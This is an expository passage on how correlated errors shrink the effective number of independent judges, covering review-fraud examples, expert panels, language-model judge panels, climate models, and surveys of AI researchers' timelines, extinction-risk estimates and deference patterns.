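Agreement can sometimes count against a claim, so discounting repeated evidence is not always enough. Suppose a shop is equally likely to be good or bad. Good shops get honest reviews, 70% of which are positive. Half of all bad shops buy fake reviews, which are all positive, and the other half get honest reviews, 30% of which are positive. A shop with eight positive reviews out of ten is almost certainly good, but a shop with ten out of ten has only a 5% chance of being good.

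Treated clay was equally common among British and Italian pots, but only bad shops buy fake reviews, so a perfect score should make a customer more suspicious of a shop than she was before reading any reviews.

Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026), in *Too Good to Be True – Individual and Collective Decision-Making with Misleading Signals*, studied decisions in which the dependence between signals varied with the truth in this way. Participants in their online experiment used signals drawn from an urn to decide whether the true state was red or blue. Some decided alone and others in groups of three. The signals were correlated for some participants and independent for others.

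Participants did poorly with the misleading signals, and groups did little better than individuals. According to Sasahara and colleagues, people in these experiments often treated correlated signals as if they were independent. Adding people to a group does little to prevent this mistake if they are likely to make it too.

Fehrler and colleagues also found that in groups whose members differed, people tended to share their information more honestly when signals could mislead than when signals were independent. Game theory had predicted this benefit, although it is not obvious why people confused by the evidence would report it more honestly.

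### Does hearing others make a group less accurate?

The experiments described so far measure how well an onlooker interprets other people's opinions. Other experiments test how hearing one another affects people's opinions. The two best known of these seem to contradict each other.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve. The students estimated quantities such as population densities and numbers of crimes, five times each. Between estimates, some saw the average of their group's answers, some saw every answer, and some saw no answers.

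When students saw one another's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's average did not become much more accurate. The students also became more confident. Sometimes, after the estimates converged, the true value lay near the edge of their range or outside it, so the range would have misled an adviser who relied on it.

*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a larger online experiment, with 1,360 people in groups of 40. Each person gave an estimate and revised it twice. In decentralised groups, everyone had the same number of contacts and saw the average of their contacts' estimates. In centralised groups, one person was connected to all the others.

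Estimates converged in both kinds of group. The average became more accurate in decentralised groups. In centralised groups, it moved towards the central person's estimate, which made it more accurate if that estimate was on the same side of the average as the true answer and less accurate otherwise.

Decentralised groups improved because people whose first estimates were more accurate tended to revise them less. Suppose a tunnel will take 50 weeks, and half the engineers say 50 while the other half say 70, for an average of 60. If the first half move a tenth of the way towards the average, to 51, and the second half move half of the way, to 65, the average falls to 58, although nobody has learned anything new about the tunnel. If both halves had moved by the same proportion, the average would have stayed at 60.

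The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Lorenz and colleagues mainly showed that social influence reduced diversity and raised confidence without much benefit to accuracy. They did not show that it made averages much worse. Becker and colleagues found the same loss of diversity, but with a gain in accuracy. Network structure cannot explain the difference, since the Zurich groups had no central person either. But the Zurich groups were much smaller, which would have made a modest improvement harder to detect. The improvement also depends on whether people who know more revise their answers less, which may vary with the question.

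The average error of the engineers' new estimates has fallen by a fifth, from 10 weeks to 8, while the gap between the two halves has shrunk by 30%, from 20 weeks to 14. An onlooker who judges the engineers' accuracy by how closely they agree will therefore overestimate how much they have improved.

### From urns to experts

Laboratory tasks can show whether people account for dependence when they have been told about it. Enke and Zimmermann's participants knew exactly how each message was produced, and many still counted A's estimate several times. A newspaper reader may well do worse, because she has to find out how experts are connected before she can correct for it. Participants also neglected dependence more when they received more messages, and most real controversies involve more than four messages.

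On the other hand, some laboratory tasks may be harder than real life because they are unfamiliar. Madsen and colleagues suggest that people may deal better with dependence in gossip or workplace rumours than in a fire investigation. A patient who knows that her two doctors trained together, or a manager who knows which colleague started a rumour, has information that the readers of those invented articles did not have.

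Most of these experiments also study the most visible kind of dependence, in which one report repeats or contains another. Readers can detect this by checking citations. For example, Yousif and colleagues mention a survey which found that more than 80% of blogs denying climate change relied on a single self-described expert on polar bears. But checking citations would not reveal that a hundred economists had all learned the same mistaken theory or started from the same 10% prior.

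In urn experiments, researchers can compare people's judgments with a correct answer because they decided how the signals were related. They have no such answer for someone who reads that nine out of ten economists expect a recession. She might be neglecting the economists' dependence if she becomes nearly certain, or underrating the economists if the forecast barely changes her mind. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often economists have been wrong together.

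## Dependence measured in real panels

Researchers can measure how often expert judges are wrong together by asking them many questions with known answers. They calculate the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges and average these correlations. The formula for n* then converts this average into an effective number of judges.

Suppose two judges each get 30 yes-or-no questions out of 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 9 questions. If they are both wrong on 20, the correlation is

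ρ = (0.20 − 0.30²) / (0.30 × 0.70) = 0.52

and together they are worth 2/1.52, or about 1.3 independent judges.

### The Delft panels

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have questioned many panels of experts, mostly on technical risks, and included questions with known answers. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, noted whether each expert's central estimate was above or below the true value and correlated these results between each pair of experts.

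In a study for American and European nuclear authorities, eight experts estimated how material disperses. Their average correlation was 0.55, which makes them worth about 1.6 independent experts. All eight guessed too low on 8 of the 23 test questions. If each had guessed too low just as often but independently of the others, we would expect all eight to do so on fewer than one question. Five investment managers who forecast Dutch office rents had an average correlation of 0.32, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent experts.

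Even these numbers may be too high, because they are based only on the direction of each error and not its size. If the errors follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.55 between their directions implies a correlation of roughly 0.76 between the errors. The eight experts would then be worth about 1.3 independent experts.

Kallen and Cooke also tested whether each panel's results were compatible with independence, and could reject it in only 12 of 26 panels. They remarked that many people would have expected more dependence, but also noticed that the result seemed to depend on the number of test questions. In their table, the test rejected independence in 10 of the 11 panels with more than 15 questions, but in only 2 of the 15 panels with fewer. Most of the panels that passed had probably answered too few questions for the test to detect dependence.

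Even after the dependence was measured, it was hard to correct for. Kallen and Cooke combined the dispersion experts' forecasts with a method that assumes the same correlation between every pair. The combined forecast was far too confident, and much worse calibrated than one that gave all eight experts equal weight.

### Why experts agree

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu treat an expert's estimate as a weighted average of several cues, such as medical tests or economic indicators, plus random noise. In their model, two experts' estimates are more strongly correlated if the cues are intercorrelated, the experts weight them similarly, and their judgements contain little noise.

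For example, two doctors use two test results to estimate a patient's recovery time. The variance of each doctor's noise is one-ninth of the variance of the weighted average. The model then gives these correlations between their estimates.

| Correlation between the two tests | Both doctors use the same weights | One weights the tests 2 to 1, the other 1 to 2 | Each doctor uses only one test, and not the same one |
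|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

If the tests are closely related, the doctors will tend to agree however they weight them. Broomell and Budescu find that the correlation between cues, such as test results, is usually the strongest influence on how much experts agree. Someone who wants a more independent second opinion should therefore look for an expert with different information rather than one who interprets the same information differently.

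Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 fantasy baseball enthusiasts, who rated players from anonymous statistics. Each of four groups saw a different set of statistics. The model predicted average correlations of 0.72, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.60 for the groups, and the actual figures were 0.66, 0.77, 0.88 and 0.61. This is a good fit, but Broomell and Budescu had estimated the participants' weights and noise from the same ratings, so they did not show that the model could predict a new panel's correlation in advance.

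These are correlations between estimates, whereas the Delft figures are correlations between errors. If two experts' estimates each correlate at 0.9 with the true values, they must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more, and would correlate at 0.81 even if the experts' errors were unrelated.

The amount of agreement that is suspicious depends on how predictable the subject is. Broomell and Budescu say that a correlation of 0.4 between two experts is excellent when the cues are very informative. The same correlation suggests, when the cues are poor, that the experts are too alike and that a more useful adviser could be found.

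### Nine language models

Language models are convenient to study because they can answer thousands of test questions. Developers also use panels of them to grade other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The study counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it.

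Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The formula gives

n* = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

which matches Kohli's figure. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, although independent models with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one. They were also all right on 290 pairs, about ten times as many as independence predicts.

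When the nine models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Two independent models of average accuracy that agreed would be wrong about 10% of the time, if their errors were split evenly between the two wrong options. An effective number of two is therefore a fair description of what unanimity was worth here, although effective numbers can be misleading for votes.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli found effective numbers between 2.0 and 2.5 on three other sets of questions. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, since the average correlation was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies.

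### Hard questions

When questions vary in difficulty, independent judges dissent less often, and their errors also look correlated. Suppose two judges are independent on every question, and each is wrong on 5% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones. If half the questions are hard, each judge is wrong 30% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.30.

Whether an onlooker should discount their agreement for this correlation depends on what she knows. If she can't tell easy questions from hard ones, the full correlation applies, and the two judges are wrong 22% of the time when they agree. If she knows that a question is easy, she can treat them as independent judges with a 5% error rate, who are wrong only 0.3% of the time when they agree. Using a correlation measured over a mixture of easy and hard questions would then make her far too sceptical.

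Kohli tried to separate difficulty from other causes of correlated errors, measuring the difficulty of each pair of sentences by how much the 100 people disagreed about it. Shuffling each model's errors among pairs of similar difficulty reduced the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.06. If the models had been independent, the majority would have been correct about 94% of the time, but it was actually correct 72% of the time. Difficulty explained only 7% of this gap, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the pairs more finely. But this measure of difficulty misses anything that people find easy and language models find hard.

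Kohli's figures for people show that differences in difficulty alone can reduce what a panel is worth. Kohli simulated ten people by drawing their answers at random from the 100 real answers for each pair of sentences. The ten were worth only 5.8 independent judges. The draws for each pair were independent, so the whole loss came from some pairs being more contentious than others.

Forecasting has an extreme version of this problem, because nobody can know in advance how an uncertain event will turn out. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions, found an average error correlation of 0.77, and concluded that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise". But each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If half the events happen, two people who pick their probabilities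 at random will have errors with a correlation of 0.75, because the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore very weak evidence that the models' forecasts are alike.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. In one set of results, from 71 models answering questions with three wrong options, pairs chose the same one 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another set, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement could still come from wrong options that anybody might find plausible. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

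### A second opinion from another model

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, which of two responses to a prompt was better. The three were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller open models were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. The correlation between the leading models' errors and the smaller models' errors was 0.07.

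These figures show roughly what a second opinion is worth to someone who has asked one leading model and would trust its answer 92%.

| Second judge | Confidence in the first answer if the second agrees | If the second disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 92% of the time | 99% | 50% |
| Another leading model | 95% | 50% |
| A small open model | 94% | 87% |

Agreement from a second leading model raises the chance that an answer is correct by only three percentage points, hardly more than agreement from a small model that is wrong a third of the time. Two leading models disagree on only about 6% of questions, but their disagreement is much more informative, because it lowers the chance that the answer is correct from fairly high to about even. A second leading model is therefore more useful for finding answers that need checking than for confirming the rest.

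The correlation of 0.56 may be somewhat too high, because answer keys contain mistakes. Suppose several models are each wrong on 5% of two-option questions, independently, and the key is wrong on 3%. Where the key is wrong, all the models that answer correctly will be marked wrong together, so the models' errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues added random mistakes to the key and found little effect, but they report this for their less accurate models, which make far more errors than the key contains.

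Combining all six leading models in the study with the five small ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority answer of these eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Extra judges who make a panel more independent are useful only if they are accurate enough. On a second, harder set of questions, the mixed panel did best.

Other panels also gave mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The paper attributes the majority's lower score to correlated errors, but much weaker members can pull a majority below its best member even without correlation. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts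 to check product data, the average correlation was 0.36 and the effective number of independent members was only 2.6, yet the panel outperformed every member.

The effective number also depends on what the panel is for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 32 models the same kinds of sentence test that Kohli used. When answers were scored as right or wrong, the models were worth about two independent votes. When used to estimate what share of people would give each answer, they were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people. A measure of how varied their errors were gave an effective number between 4.2 and 6.5.

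A panel's record in one subject may not apply to another. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different companies. They were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, but they were on 6 of 198 science questions. After examination, the paper classified four of these six as genuine shared errors, each caused by a convention or assumption that all the models had adopted, such as reporting an energy per mole.

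### Climate models

Nobody can yet check a forecast of the climate in 2100, so researchers have to judge the independence of climate models by how the models were built and whether they have similar errors in their simulations of the past.

Many climate models were developed from the same earlier models. Kuma and colleagues (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, point out that research centres often share code, both internally and with each other, which makes their models' results statistically dependent. The problem was worse in the sixth round of the international project that compares these models than in the fifth.

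Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, examined how well 24 models reproduced the climate of the twentieth century. Using two methods, they found that the effective number of models was much smaller than 24. Some models from different centres were also similar, so keeping only one model from each centre would not have removed the dependence.

Counting related models separately can shift a forecast as well as make it too confident. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) uses 13 selected models to estimate a 72% probability that warming will exceed 2°C in a scenario with moderate emissions. With all 24 available models, the probability rises to 85%. Only some of the extra models were variants of ones already included, so double counting may explain only part of the increase.

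Shared code adds no correlated errors if it is correct, just as following a leader who is never wrong adds none. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) notes that models should be expected to share much where the physics is well understood. Shared errors are a greater danger where the physics is less well understood. RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, warns that a result common to all models might then reflect a shared error and nothing about the real world. It also notes that the average of all the models generally matches observations better than any single model does, so their errors must partly cancel.

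Testing an old finding on new models is not a fully independent check if the new models have inherited the old code. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) warns that a good fit to past climate does not show that models will predict the future well, because modellers have put much effort into adjusting them to fit the past. These adjustments could also hide dependence between models by removing their shared errors about the past but not their shared errors about the future.

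## Counting heads in surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers, like climate models, produce long-range forecasts that nobody can yet check, but the surveys draw on many more judges. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the largest series and has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and released them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

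### The main results

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six major conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

The researchers estimated when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, a milestone AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. The table shows the year by which their combined forecast gives it a 50% chance of happening.

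| Survey | Respondents | 50% likely by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, a year earlier than AI Impacts first reported.)

Researchers also estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2024 the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. In 2023 the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports.

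The doubled median makes the change look larger than it was. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. In 2024, 51% of respondents said 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the share in 2023 was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question.

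The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

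### Many respondents, few effective judges

Thousands of answers are very useful for finding out what AI researchers believe. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 23 percentage points in the answers of the 1,321 researchers who responded to the general question about extinction in 2023. Chance in who answered would therefore typically move their average by only about 0.6 points.

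AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's defence of the survey's methods, points out that the results refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. That conclusion doesn't require the researchers to be independent, because they would still be worried even if they had all got the idea from one book.

The number of respondents matters much less for finding out how dangerous AI is, because averaging does not remove the errors respondents share. The formula for the effective number of judges gives these results for surveys of three sizes.

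| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 352 respondents are worth | 1,580 are worth | 2,778 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 352 | 1,580 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 78 | 94 | 97 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If respondents' errors had a correlation of 0.05, the 2023 survey would be worth only about one more independent judge than the 2016 survey, although it had eight times as many respondents. This correlation is only illustrative, since nobody can measure the real one without knowing the right answers, and nobody knows them yet. It is low compared with the 0.55 among the Delft experts on dispersion. At 0.55, even 2,778 people would be worth fewer than two independent judges.

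A researcher's error here is the distance between their estimate and the probability that all the available evidence supports, since a single catastrophe, or its absence, could not show whether 10% was the right estimate. The standard deviation of 23 percentage points reflects only how much researchers differ from one another. If their errors also had a correlation of 0.01, the shared part would typically be 2.3 points, rising to 5.3 points at a correlation of 0.05 and 7.7 at 0.1. Even 2.3 points is nearly four times the sampling error, and asking more researchers would not reduce the shared error.

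### Answers that depend on the wording

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation. In 2024 the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the 50% date for every task. The gap was 69 years in 2023 and 104 in 2022. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines should be able to take over every occupation as soon as they can do every task.

AI Impacts assigns most questions at random, so the two dates are unlikely to come from different kinds of researcher. If the questions describe the same event, at least one of the dates must be wrong by at least 28 years, however many people answer.

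Respondents may have understood the questions about tasks and occupations differently. Someone asked about every occupation may picture a surgeon or plumber and think of difficulties that "every task" does not bring to mind. They may also consider whether anyone would hire the machine, although AI Impacts asks only whether machines could do the work. Portfolio reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large but thinks that differences in definition and phrasing explain part of it. Even if respondents did interpret the questions differently, the choice of wording can shift the forecast by half a century.

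The questions about extinction gave steadier results. In 2023, AI Impacts used three versions: a general one, one about extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, and one about outcomes caused by people's inability to control AI. The general version had a median of 5%, and one of the narrower versions had a median of 10%. These medians are inconsistent, because a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. But answers were bunched at 5% and 10%, so a small difference between the groups answering each version could explain the gap.

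A more drastic change of format had a much larger effect in a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts describes. Respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those given in the usual format.

AI Impacts replies that researchers have observed this effect only once and that nobody knows which format gives better answers. It adds that if reflection reduced the number, respondents who have thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI should give lower estimates, but theirs are similar or somewhat higher. This is a reasonable defence of the 5%. But if the percentage format did inflate the answers, it would have done so for nearly everyone, including researchers who had never met or read the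 same books.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers objected, it changed the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

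The two statements are quite different. A panelist who is sure that 23% of her colleagues will choose "rapid" is also sure that most of them won't. The design of such questions makes the answers somewhat dependent on one another, because every panelist is predicting the same group's opinion. A panelist who disagrees with the others should still predict what they will say, so her answer may not show her own view. The question about AGI before 2100 also asks what most panelists will agree on, though a vote on whether AGI exists may be easier to predict than a choice between three scenarios.

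### When a whole field changes its mind

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. If researchers had changed their minds for unrelated reasons, shifts toward earlier and later dates would largely have cancelled out. Such a large overall shift suggests a common cause.

The cause could have been a shared mood. AI researchers read the same news and attend the same conferences, so a year of excitement could have led most of them to expect too much. The cause could also have been good evidence, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and a competent researcher should have taken both into account.

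Even if researchers all responded reasonably to the same evidence, their opinions are not independent. If the progress of language models in those months was a poor guide to the progress of AI in general, thousands of researchers were misled at once. Someone who had already followed the news about ChatGPT should also be careful not to count that evidence again when she sees the survey.

Some of the change in timelines may have come from a different mix of respondents. AI Impacts invited authors from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023. It reports that the wider group gave similar answers about existential risk, so a large effect on the timelines is less likely but still possible.

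Repeated revisions in the same direction can suggest shared error rather than good updating. People who already make full use of the evidence cannot predict which way their next revision will go, because if they could, they would make it now. All three revisions since 2016 brought the date closer, as they would if researchers kept underestimating progress. This is weak evidence, however, because the revision between 2016 and 2022 was only a year or two, and three unpredictable revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

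The forecasts have also changed less than the drop in the expected wait suggests. The wait fell by 27 years between 2016 and 2024, from 45 years to 18, but eight years passed in that time, so the forecast date moved only 19 years earlier.

### Forecasts that missed on the same side

Events have already settled some shorter-range forecasts. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts said 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. Across this question and three others about the best scores on language model tests, the experts gave an average probability of about 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10%.

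The newer panel seems to have had the same trouble. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent results on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Misses like these are the most direct evidence of shared error in AI forecasting because they come from checking forecasts against outcomes, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. An event given a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time, and when it does, everyone who doubted it will have erred in the same direction. The four questions from 2022 also all depended on how quickly language models would improve. One surprise could have made all four forecasts wrong, so they should count as perhaps one or two failures.

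If the panels do tend to predict slower progress than occurs, an onlooker should move the panels' dates for similar benchmarks earlier. She has less reason to change their estimates of danger, because someone can be wrong about how fast AI will improve without being wrong about whether it will be safe. She should also check whether forecasters have already corrected themselves. The superforecasters' 2022 predictions were further off than the experts', but in 2026 the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did.

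This difference appears in the panel's forecasts about long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

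Superforecasters, experts and members of the public could all start from the same published figure and extend the same trend, so the public's forecast should not count as confirming the experts'. The institute also asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, and the median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The groups' forecasts nearly matched when the latest data were a close guide but differed more on this question, which depended more on judgment.

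### Who replies and how well they forecast

A survey can mislead even if its respondents are completely independent. Suppose half of all researchers would put the risk at 2% and the other half at 20%, so that the true average is 11%. If 10% of the less worried half and 20% of the more worried half reply, the overall response rate is 15% and the average answer is 14%, however many researchers are invited.

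A reader who commented on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), an online summary of the 2023 results, suspected response bias. She thought many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently from those who responded.

AI Impacts has several replies. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest at the questions on extinction. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median estimate of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

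The last of these is the best evidence, since people who have hardly thought about AI risk are unlikely to have answered in order to promote concern about it. But it does not show what the other 85% would have said. Some known differences in participation would have lowered the estimates of risk. For example, people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and they gave higher estimates. Non-response may well have moved the results by a few points, but it probably did not produce all the concern.

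Less careful selection can skew the results much more. Before a public event at Harvard University, the audience's average answer to a similar question was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to the self-selected audience, and lists other possible causes, including changes to the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

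AI Impacts probably surveys too few people at the companies that build the most advanced systems, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws its sample. Interviews can reach such people, but the interviewer chooses whom to ask, like a builder who picks his own references. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, recounts that the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI laboratories. One put the chance of human extinction at about a half and another at 10% or more. Palisade says that the twelve are not a representative sample. It found them through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

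A separate doubt is whether AI researchers forecast well, since knowing how to train a neural network does not make someone good at predicting what society will do with it. AI Impacts agrees that researchers' forecasts are often inconsistent, and notes that when answers vary so much, individual answers must be fairly inaccurate on average.

Forecasting errors largely cancel out in a large survey if they are independent and as often too high as too low. But an estimate of a small risk has more room to be too high than too low, so random errors would raise the average even if no researcher had influenced another. The median is less affected, which is one reason to prefer the median of 10% to the average of 18.3%.

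### What the disagreement shows

AI researchers disagree too much to look like people repeating one authority. In 2023, the middle 90% of answers to the general question about extinction ran from 0% to 70%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is also divided. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it at most a 30% chance.

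In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from the uncertainty each expert expressed, and about half from disagreement between experts. If all the experts had adopted one person's forecasts, the disagreement would have disappeared.

Language models agreed more closely than the researchers did on the same question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the middle 90% of models gave figures between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their standard deviation was 4.6 points, a fifth of the researchers'. Developers train these models on many of the same texts, so their agreement should count for much less than agreement among independent experts.

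But a wide spread does not rule out a large shared error, which would move all the answers together. Disagreement can even make a shared error look harmless by lowering the correlation. A typical shared error of 5 points would produce a correlation of only 0.05 among researchers whose answers have a standard deviation of 23 points, but 0.54 among the language models. It would shift the average equally in both cases, so a low correlation is reassuring only if the individual errors are also small.

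Answers would also spread widely if respondents had split into two camps, each following a leader with opposing views. In 2023, AI Impacts found that 68% of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, and nearly half of that group put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. Many respondents were both hopeful and concerned, which is some evidence against a neat division into believers and sceptics. But we can't tell from their answers whose arguments each of them had relied on.

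## Who depends on whom among AI risk experts

*Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports the results of a short survey of 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. The survey, conducted in October 2022, asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most about when advanced AI will arrive.

### The same ten people

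The survey grew out of a complaint in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022), a post on the same forum. The post suggests that most people who quote a date probably haven't worked it out themselves. They might therefore be treating each other's dates as separate opinions when all of them came from the same ten or so people.

The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Both were at least twice as common as any other answer. Next came the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Respondents named these four about equally often, and at least twice as often as almost anyone further down. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third hardly changed the results.

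The survey also counted these people in clusters, on the view that some of them rely on similar assumptions. One cluster contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and "biological anchors", Cotra's method of forecasting AI by comparing the computing power it needs with the computing power used by brains and evolution. Another contained Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Kokotajlo was in a cluster of his own.

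Whether such clusters are real makes a large difference. Suppose, using invented shares, that in a very large community 30% of people adopt Cotra's date, 10% adopt each of the other four people's dates, and the remaining 30% judge independently. If everyone is equally accurate and the five leaders' errors are unrelated, the community's average date is as accurate as the average of 7.7 independent people. If Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano always err together, the equivalent number of independent people falls to 3.7.

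The survey probably understates how much people defer. One commenter suspected that respondents liked to say they had their own views, and suggested that the results show whom people claim to defer to. Someone in the same thread also pointed out that some of the less popular sources may defer to the popular ones. But anyone could answer, and the invitation appeared in a post about deference, which may have attracted people who already knew that they deferred. The survey also did not ask how much weight respondents gave each person, or define what counted as deferring rather than judging for oneself.

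The ranking is also four years old. The survey took place a month before ChatGPT's release, and forecasters now share much more public data, such as METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. People may therefore depend less on Cotra and more on the same few charts, in which case their errors would still be correlated.

Kokotajlo has become far better known through *AI 2027*, a scenario that he and four others published in 2025. The date came from Kokotajlo's own forecast, so the scenario doesn't represent five independent forecasts of 2027. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and one co-author's was 2031.

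### Tools and agents

Most AI researchers do not write on these forums, and many have never met the arguments that people make there. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors at a leading conference, and received 111 responses. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

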